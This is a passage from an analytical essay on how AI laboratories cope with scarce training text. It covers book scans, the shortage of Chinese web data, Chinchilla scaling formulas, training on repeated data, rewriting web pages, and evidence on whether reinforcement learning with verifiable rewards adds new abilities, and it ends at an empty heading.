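Some companies are turning to text that was never online. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes a 404 Media report on ISBNdb, which offers AI laboratories scans of between 1,000 and a million printed books. The firm promotes books from before 2022 as free of AI writing. One bookseller told 404 Media that his weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April, and that the buyers ignored the price.

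These purchases suggest that laboratories value human text highly, but the purchases add little to the amount of training data. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of a 58-trillion-token training set. A laboratory would buy them for their quality, or for subjects that the web covers badly.

### The Chinese-language web

The number of internet users can be a poor indicator of the amount of usable text, as Chinese shows. According to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), a repost of a commentary on China's AI industry, nearly a fifth of the world's internet users are Chinese, but only 1.3 per cent of websites use the language, down from 4.3 per cent in 2013. Unless the total number of websites more than tripled over that period, the number of Chinese-language websites fell.

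Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites the internet tracker W3Techs for the same 1.3 per cent of websites in Chinese, against nearly half in English, 6 per cent in Spanish and 5 per cent in Japanese. Counting websites probably overstates the shortage of Chinese text, because a few very large sites can hold a lot of it. Chinese made up 5.2 per cent of the data in the Common Crawl web archive in 2024, and English 43.2 per cent, according to Table.Media's *AI* (2024). Even 5.2 per cent is small for a language with so many users, and would be about 7 trillion of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens before any filtering.

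Chinese users write a great deal, but much of it is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers. Public sources have also shrunk. The commentary on HotAir reports that China's Supreme People's Court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023. Court rulings are long, carefully written and full of reasoning, so losing them is probably worse than losing the same number of ordinary pages.

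Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have assembled very large training sets, such as Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. They can train on English and other languages, and on model-written text. What a model learns in one language often helps it in another, but English text contains little about Chinese case law or local administration. The Chinese government doesn't seem to expect the web to fill such gaps. In June 2026, its National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

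## What extra text is worth as compute grows

Once a laboratory has used nearly all the suitable text it can get, its compute may still grow fivefold in a year while its text grows by a few per cent. How much this limits its models depends on how much extra text would improve them and whether extra compute can make up for the shortage.

### The formula and the data floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. This is the work behind the Chinchilla rule, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They also fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted to measure algorithmic progress:

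loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 per cent, and doubling the amount of text cuts the third by 18 per cent.

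If the text is fixed, a larger model shrinks only the second term. The loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the largest version of Llama 3. The formula gives

loss = 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084 = 1.820

With the same 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 1.774, so spending more compute on model size could lower the loss by at most 0.046. To lower it further, the laboratory would need more text or a better way to learn from the text it has.

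### One year of growth

Suppose the 15 trillion tokens are all the suitable text this laboratory can find, and the supply grows by 3 per cent in a year. If the laboratory adds the extra 450 billion tokens to the training data for a model of the same size, the loss falls by about 0.0007. Growth of 10 per cent would lower it by 0.0022.

If the text stays the same and the laboratory uses five times the compute to train a model with five times the parameters, the loss falls by just under 0.020. The supply of text would have to grow at 3 per cent a year for 32 years to lower the loss by the same amount.

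If there is plenty of unused text, the laboratory can instead split the extra compute equally between parameters and tokens, increasing each by a factor of 2.24. The loss then falls by about 0.028. This requires nearly 19 trillion new tokens, but the year's growth supplied only 450 billion, so most would have to come from the existing stock.

However, the 2022 constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse.

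The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply that a laboratory should use about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 that Chinchilla itself used, whereas the published formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the Chinchilla rule.

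| Growth in one year | Fall in loss, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3% more text, same model | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 5× compute, all spent on model size | 0.0195 | 0.0191 |
| 5× compute, shared equally between model size and new text | 0.0280 | 0.0189 |

The 3 per cent of new text is worth even less with the corrected constants. In the third case, new text no longer helps, because the model already has 37.5 tokens per parameter, more than the corrected formula recommends. Its developers would do better to enlarge the model first. Even the best division of the extra compute, about 3.4 times the parameters and 1.5 times the text, would lower the loss by only 0.0196.

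New text becomes more valuable as compute grows, so the two are complementary. If all the extra compute goes into model size, each year's gain is 42 per cent smaller than the last, because the part of the loss that depends on model size keeps shrinking. After three years, with 125 times the compute, the loss has fallen by 0.037 on the 2022 constants. It would have fallen by 0.067 with enough new text to split the extra compute equally between model size and data. On the corrected constants, the falls are 0.036 without the new text and 0.044 with it.

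This explains how text can be essential to AI progress while the web's growth contributes little. Three years of equal sharing would take the training set from 15 trillion to 168 trillion tokens. A laboratory could find that many only in a large existing stock of text, since 3 per cent annual growth would add about 1.4 trillion tokens to the original 15 trillion in that time.

The calculation is only an illustration. The model has 25 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula, and is trained on 30 times as much text as any of them. The estimate of B in the corrected fit has a standard error of about 1,300, which is more than half the estimate itself. It's also not known how much a fall of 0.02 in loss would improve a model at writing software or diagnosing an illness.

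The formula may also understate how much large models need text. It adds separate terms for model size and text, so it implies that small and large models gain equally from the same extra text. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several passes on 100 million to 400 million tokens. Having less text hurt the larger models more. If this holds at frontier scale, a shortage of text will hold back models more as they grow than the worked example suggests.

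### Training on the same text again

The simplest alternative to finding new text is training on the same text again. In 2023, most developers of large language models still trained on each page only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes, to find out how much developers could gain by repeating text.

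They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective amount of text:

effective D = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. For four passes, R is 3 and the formula gives an effective D of 3.7U, so four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. In the largest experiment, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion.

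Each further pass through the same text adds less than the one before, and no number of further passes is worth more than 16 times the original text. But the first few are a good substitute for new text. In the worked year, the laboratory could split its extra compute between a larger model and 2.24 passes through its 15 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts that this would reduce loss by 0.0276, almost as much as the 0.0280 from new text.

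Their formula can't describe the harm that repetition can do. After too many passes, a model overfits. It begins to memorise particular passages at the expense of patterns that also hold in new text, and its loss on unseen text starts to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, but they expected that better training settings could prevent it and left it out of the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a cost for it. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, every repeated token counts as fresh text, but the loss also includes a penalty:

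penalty = P × R × N / U

P is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. A large model trained on little text has the most capacity to memorise it.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each formula recommends for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The original Chinchilla formula recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommends 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the most detailed version of the new formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The new formula's model had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 17.7, compared with 19.3 for Muennighoff and colleagues' and 20.4 for Chinchilla's.

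This doesn't settle the best number of passes, which also depends on the training settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that Lovelace and colleagues' recommendations are poorer because they kept these settings the same at every model size. Another setting is the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches can give a lower loss on repeated text, even when training must finish by a fixed deadline.

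In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text more directly. If a model trained twice on 10 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained once on 19 billion, the 10 billion repeated tokens were worth 9 billion fresh ones, or 0.9 each. In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, tokens in the second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes when the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten when it trained on 300.

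They also found a reason earlier studies disagreed about large models. When they kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they let the text grow with the model, the best number hardly changed. A laboratory can therefore expect repetition to stop helping sooner if its models grow while its text doesn't.

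Their formula for the cost, compared with the same amount of fresh text, is

extra loss in bits per byte = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × N / U

For the 400-billion-parameter model and its 15 trillion tokens, four passes give z = 0.08 and an extra loss of about 0.0014. That is less than the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong considered large enough to measure reliably. On this evidence, a frontier laboratory could train on its text four times with almost no extra loss.

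Repetition does more harm if compute keeps growing and the text does not. After two years of fivefold annual growth, shared equally between model size and training data, the laboratory would train a model with 2 trillion parameters for five passes over the same text. Repetition would add about 0.010 bits per byte to the loss, or 0.03 in the units of the worked year. With fresh text, the two years of growth would have lowered the loss by 0.050 in those units, so repetition would cancel more than half of the gain. This estimate applies a formula to a model thousands of times larger than those used to fit it. Still, it suggests that repetition could replace new text for a year or two of growth, but not much longer without a better training method.

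The order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that, for the same number of passes, repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next could raise the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Spreading the repeats out takes no extra text or compute, so judging repetition by the number of passes alone can overstate the harm it has to do.

### Spending more compute on scarce text

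Kim and colleagues asked how well models could perform with a fixed supply of text and no limit on compute. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the length of 1,500 novels. With ordinary methods, more passes over the text and more parameters soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that occurs often in the text can overcome this pull more easily than a detail that occurs once. Developers normally use a little weight decay, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With that change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Lovelace and colleagues later found that strong weight decay reduced the penalty for repetition by about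 70 per cent.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text whose predictions are combined. The models start from different random parameters and see the text in different orders, so they tend to learn somewhat different things. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues estimate that with both remedies, training on 200 million tokens could match the ordinary method trained on up to 5.17 times as much text. They calculated this limit by extending their curves to infinitely large models and ensembles. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary method on 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a more than fivefold gain at every dataset size,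 but 1.6 billion tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 trained on.

Training such an ensemble takes an enormous amount of compute. The five models have 7 billion parameters altogether, whereas the Chinchilla-optimal number for 200 million tokens is only 10 million. At the same ratio, 15 trillion tokens would require 525 trillion parameters. One pass would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 1,300 times the compute of the 400-billion-parameter model, and an ensemble of this kind needs many passes. If compute continues to grow fivefold a year, a single pass would become feasible in four or five years.

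The finished model doesn't have to be that large. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models produce text, then trained one small model on a mixture of this text and the original. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a model trained on the original text plus the output of a single model of its own size did better than the model that wrote the output. Keeping the human text in the mixture avoided the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described.

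Tests with such small amounts of text have become their own research field. In one benchmark, slowrun, every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of FineWeb, with practically no limit on compute. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), work on this benchmark shows that ensembles and strong regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting) keep helping well past the point where ordinary training overfits.

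### Hiding words instead of finding new ones

Another approach is to make each pass different. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from those before it, so a second pass repeats the same exercises. A diffusion language model learns by filling in missing tokens. The training program hides a different random set in each pass, so one page provides many exercises.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in a single pass through the data, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models to make the best use of a given amount of compute. But diffusion models benefit from far more passes through the same text. Using a formula fitted to more than 21,000 training runs, Ni and colleagues predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could go through a trillion tokens about 1,100 times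 before its loss began to rise. By the 6ND rule, that would take 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the compute of the 400-billion-parameter model, which is 40 times as large.

Diffusion models had also beaten ordinary autoregressive models in direct comparisons where text was scarce, including those in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). Xu and colleagues suspected that the ordinary models had lost only because they were trained with too little weight decay. On 100 million tokens, with the usual weight decay, their diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and their ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's advantage disappeared. The ordinary model's slightly lower loss doesn't show that it was better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its loss.

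Hiding words still helped a little. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random words hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. At 3 per cent a year, the supply of text would take about nine years to grow that much. But the method also uses more compute per token.

### When only some of the text is scarce

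A laboratory rarely runs short of every kind of text at once. It may have trillions of tokens of English but only a few million on a rare disease or in a language with few speakers. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this imbalance in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. Their main experiments mixed a limited amount of German text with as much English as the models needed.

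The number of passes through the scarce text is

passes = share of scarce text in training × total training tokens / amount of scarce text

Given 50 million German tokens, a model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up 1.9 per cent of its training data. Over about 54 billion training tokens, it saw the German text roughly 20 times. Across the experiments, the best number of passes rose to between 15 and 20. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that four passes were nearly as good as fresh text when a model trains only on the repeated text. The constant supply of new English seems to keep the model learning general patterns, so it can see the German more often before it overfits.

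This makes a small collection of specialised text more useful than its token count suggests, and lets a laboratory cope with a shortage of text in one subject more easily than with a general shortage. Yet new German text still improved the best result the models could reach, and the improvement was very predictable. The growth of the web may therefore matter more to a subject or language with little text than to English as a whole, provided that people are adding pages on that subject or in that language.

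Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best pages with accepting slightly worse ones. After 30 billion training tokens, models that used the top tenth of their web pages reached a loss of 2.33, while those limited to the top hundredth, which had only 26 million different tokens to repeat, reached 2.80. But less strict selection isn't always better. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* cites an experiment in which several passes through filtered text beat a collection ten times the size, after the weight decay was tuned. How strictly a laboratory should filter depends on how much text would remain and how much compute it has.

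### Rewriting web pages

Synthetic data is training data written by a model, and rewriting is one of the main ways to make it. A developer gives a model a web page and asks for a new version, such as a list of questions and answers or a tutorial. A forum thread about a leaking tap might become a set of instructions with the tools listed first. If the model makes no mistakes, the new version presents the same facts in another form. Rewriting differs from collecting AI-written pages online because the developer chooses the source and the format.

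Rewriting costs compute, about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads and about as many for each token it writes. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) therefore count the total as

total compute = 6ND + 4 × N_r × r × D

N_r is the size of the rewriting model, and r is the share of the training text that it has rewritten. If the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 10 operations per parameter in total, compared with 6 for an ordinary token. Rewriting is worthwhile only if the trained model learns enough from the new version to justify using two thirds more compute.

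In its first set of experiments, the laboratory had more web text than it could use, and a finished model, SmolLM2, did the rewriting. The share of rewritten text that gave the best predictions of general web text rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²². With the larger amount of compute, a model with 22 billion parameters trained on this mixture reached 0.98 bits per byte, compared with 1.06 for a similar model trained on web text alone. It also did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 collections of text despite using about a tenth of the training compute, which shows that a model can learn from the output of a weaker one and surpass it.

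Some of that gain probably came from text the new model had not been trained on. SmolLM2 had trained on far more code and mathematics than the web collection contained, so its rewrites could include some of what it had learned. For code and mathematics, the best share of rewritten text reached 100 per cent.

Roberts and colleagues removed most of this advantage in their second set of experiments. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text and trained the rewriting model on the same text. This model had as many parameters as the model it helped train. They needed a stronger model only to teach the rewriting model its task, with 1,000 rewritten documents totaling 7 million tokens. The models they trained had between 550 million and 3 billion parameters.

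Without rewrites, these models began to overfit after about three passes, and adding rewrites lowered the loss at every model size. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 per cent with enough compute for 3 passes to 71 per cent with enough for 24. For answering factual questions, however, the original text alone was better until the laboratory had enough compute for more than about 6 passes.

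A model can learn more from a rewritten page even if the rewrite adds almost no new information. It doesn't learn everything on a page in one pass, and a second version may let it connect facts it learned separately. Rewriting also uses compute to present the information better, much as a teacher can make a difficult textbook easier to learn from without adding to it.

The gains from rewriting depend on the original text. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less with the *DataComp-LM* collection than with FineWeb-Edu. They tried only four styles. They also cite earlier work by Qin and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a growing amount of synthetic mathematics and found that the gains levelled off at about 300 billion tokens, or about 2 per cent of Llama 3's training set.

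### From small models to frontier ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones we need to explain. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion tokens of unique text, and the worked example has 2,500 times as much. The largest run by Roberts and colleagues used 10²² operations, and the worked example uses 3,600 times as many.

Small experiments can still predict larger ones. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and its forecast for a run 33 times as large was within 1.1 per cent of the measured loss. But in the worked example, an error of 1.1 per cent in the loss would be 0.020, as much as a year's growth in compute reduced it. A formula can therefore predict a frontier model's loss well and still be too imprecise to show whether its developers should buy more text.

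The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the effects of model size and text depend on each other. When both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, they predicted results far outside the grid about equally well. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of that grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large.

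Several studies have found that a second pass over the same text is nearly as good as fresh text. This result is relatively safe to extend to frontier models, which have much more text per parameter than the small models that overfit badly. The fivefold gain from ensembles and weight decay is much less certain at that scale, since nobody has publicly tested it with anything close to a trillion tokens.

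If the fivefold gain did carry over, it would be equivalent to having five times as much text. Training sets are growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would use up the stock just under two years later than otherwise. The web's growth of 3 per cent a year delays this by less than two months. Even on a cautious reading, then, better use of existing text can help more than new text over the next few years, as long as laboratories have the compute to spare.

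But compute can only make up for a shortage of text, not for facts missing from it. A laboratory can repeat its medical pages, hide words in them or rewrite them as tutorials, but if they all date from before a drug trial, the model can't learn from them whether the drug worked. Someone has to run the trial and record the result first.

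## Whether targeted training adds what web text does not

If targeted training adds something that web text doesn't, models should have improved faster once laboratories began to use it on a large scale, and they did. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Over two years the difference comes to 16 points, most of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

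### What changed in 2024

This change of pace is hard to explain by the slow growth of the web or the steady growth of training compute. Growth in the supply of new chips even slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures for the computing capacity that chipmakers sold each quarter. However, laboratories did change how they trained their models after pretraining.

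The timing fits the targeted-training view but doesn't prove it. Reasoning models use far more compute per question because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and some of their higher scores come from that extra compute. Laboratories were also improving their pretraining data in the same years. The non-reasoning models aren't a proper control group either, because once reasoning models did better, laboratories presumably turned their best base models into reasoning models, so the remaining non-reasoning models were no longer their best work.

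Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired it. GPT-5, which had much more reinforcement learning, became the company's leading model. A better model in 2025 therefore didn't require more training compute. But GPT-5 may also have had better pretraining text, and it can spend longer on each answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the targeted training contributed.

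### One attempt or many

A model trained with RLVR, in which an automatic check decides the reward, usually scores higher than its base model. It may have learned something new or just become more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both models many attempts at each problem.

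Their measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will usually seem unable to solve it if given one attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches new abilities, the trained model should still be ahead of the base model after hundreds of attempts, whereas the base model should catch up if RLVR only improves reliability.

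Yue and colleagues compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR on mathematics. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The base models caught up, and usually overtook the trained ones. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
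|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RLVR | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

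A model that can guess hundreds of times might get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems it had solved in one school-level set, at least one of its explanations was correct. Programming is a better test, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The programming results followed the same pattern.

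RLVR is valuable even if it only improves reliability, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the one correct attempt in 256, and most benchmarks score a single attempt. But its gains would then be limited. If a base model can solve 69 per cent of the problems given enough attempts, RLVR could raise its single-attempt score from 10 per cent to at most about 69 per cent. To go further, the laboratory would need a better base model, and the supply of text would matter again.

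The limit may not apply to all targeted training. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. Demonstrations can therefore add abilities that the base model lacks, if a person or another model already has them.

### Longer training

ProRL, a method published in 2025, is the usual counterexample. Its developers trained for longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. RLVR often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, and ProRL periodically replaces that copy so that the model can keep changing. The developers reported that the trained model could solve problems that the starting model failed even with many attempts.

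In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this on each question separately. They gave the starting model and the trained one the same number of attempts at each of 3,404 questions, up to 8,192 on the mathematics and more on some puzzles. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

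The puzzles show both effects. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share of correct first attempts from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both it and the original model solved everything. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on the first attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the original model, but after 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent to the original's 40. On three other puzzles, it stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. So ProRL probably extended what the model could do, mostly outside mathematics, where 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were. But the model lost more questions than it gained, and some of these gains and losses would have been due to chance, since a model that very rarely solves a question may or may not do so in a given set of attempts.

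Also, the starting model in this comparison had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it may have learned much of what RLVR can teach.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test in which a team gave its base and trained models 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. However, 30 problems is a small test, and the team had not tried ProRL's recipe.

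### Why the trained models solve fewer problems

RLVR may make a model lose the ability to solve some problems because developers keep training it on ones it can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a typical run gives the model eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model probably solves that problem about one time in eight, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost certain. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model repeat the methods it already uses most and drop the rarer ones that other problems need.

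In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model made 20 training passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-attempt score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the share it solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They used a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that makes failed attempts less likely even when every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves more probability for methods the model hasn't tried.

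They then designed a method that gives most weight to such problems. On a 2025 contest with 30 problems, it raised the number solved in 256 attempts from 16 to 19. On three larger tests, its result was within half a percentage point of the base model's. These results are good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to narrow what a model can do, but weaker evidence that RLVR extends it.

Adding a few of a teacher's solutions to training seems to do more than ordinary RLVR alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then ran ordinary RLVR, and went through this whole cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary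 RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. This took only about 60 demonstrations per model, a tiny amount of text, but the developers had to choose them for each model.

### Building new methods from old steps

In most of these studies, nobody knows everything that was in the pretraining data, so a method that looks new may already have been there. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle.

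The puzzle consists of rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. Suppose the rules are dff → b, ae → c and bc → a. The model can then reduce the word dffae to a in three steps:

dffae → bae → bc → a

The model was pretrained only on single steps of this kind. In the next stage, it received a reward if it ended on the right letter, with a limit of 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit. The model could save tokens by combining two rules and going straight from bae to a, but its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

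The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. Every step follows known rules, so Abdulsalam and colleagues could check how the model solved them. It first became better at single steps, then began to use valid shortcuts and reuse the ones it had found. Another method, which only imitates the model's successful attempts, led to faster improvement at first but then levelled off. It copied invalid steps that happened to occur in successful attempts, whereas RLVR also trains the model to avoid steps that are common in failed ones.

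They repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, with the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before RLVR, the model solved 39 of 40 short problems but hardly any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 57 of 160 longer problems in 16 attempts. Both tasks are artificial, but it is hard to explain this result as the model only becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve.

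However, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR reaches new problems by making a model more reliable at individual steps it can already do. Small gains at each step multiply, as in Depue's example of a 100-step job. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, but at 90 per cent per step it succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The model hasn't learned any new step, so someone interested in how it works could call this sharpening. But it can now solve a problem that it would never have solved in practice, and someone who needs that problem solved could reasonably call this a new ability.

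Studies of the models' internal workings haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, whose link to reasoning appeared only during RLVR. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's output without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true because the two studies looked at different parts of what a model does.

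### Why RLVR needs pretraining

RLVR strengthens what a model did in its successful attempts, so it works only if some attempts succeed. GPT-4's tokenizer has about 100,000 tokens, and a model that chose among them at random would produce one particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough that a model finds a correct one within eight attempts, or within a few hundred. In *The Era of Exploration*, the researcher Yiding Jiang describes pretraining as an "exploration tax" that a developer incurs before reinforcement learning starts.

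Jiang thinks this also explains why small models reason much better after they train on a larger model's solutions. They probably had trouble finding good solutions on their own, and the larger model had already found them. If the small models were too small to reason, training on the solutions wouldn't help.

A model doesn't need to solve every training problem at the start. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65 per cent of them at least once, presumably because practice on other problems helped. Some of the initial failures were bad luck, though. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail it eight times in a row about two times in three, so the model could already solve many of these problems occasionally before training.

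The quality of pretraining matters as well as the number of early successes. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which RLVR makes a poor base model worse at reasoning. If the model rarely reasons correctly to begin with, the reward can strengthen flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In the letter puzzle, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining text showed several reductions in a row. Models pretrained mostly on isolated reductions never learned to use shortcuts reliably, even when the total number of reductions was the same.

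New web text can therefore determine whether targeted training works. If programmers invent a new language, a model that has read nothing about it will write no programs that run, so RLVR will have nothing to reward. Once enough documentation is online for one program in a hundred to work, RLVR can raise the success rate from there. But this takes a small amount of the right text rather than general growth of the web, and the 60 demonstrations in the work by Cai and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could sometimes write that text itself.

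### How much information a reward carries

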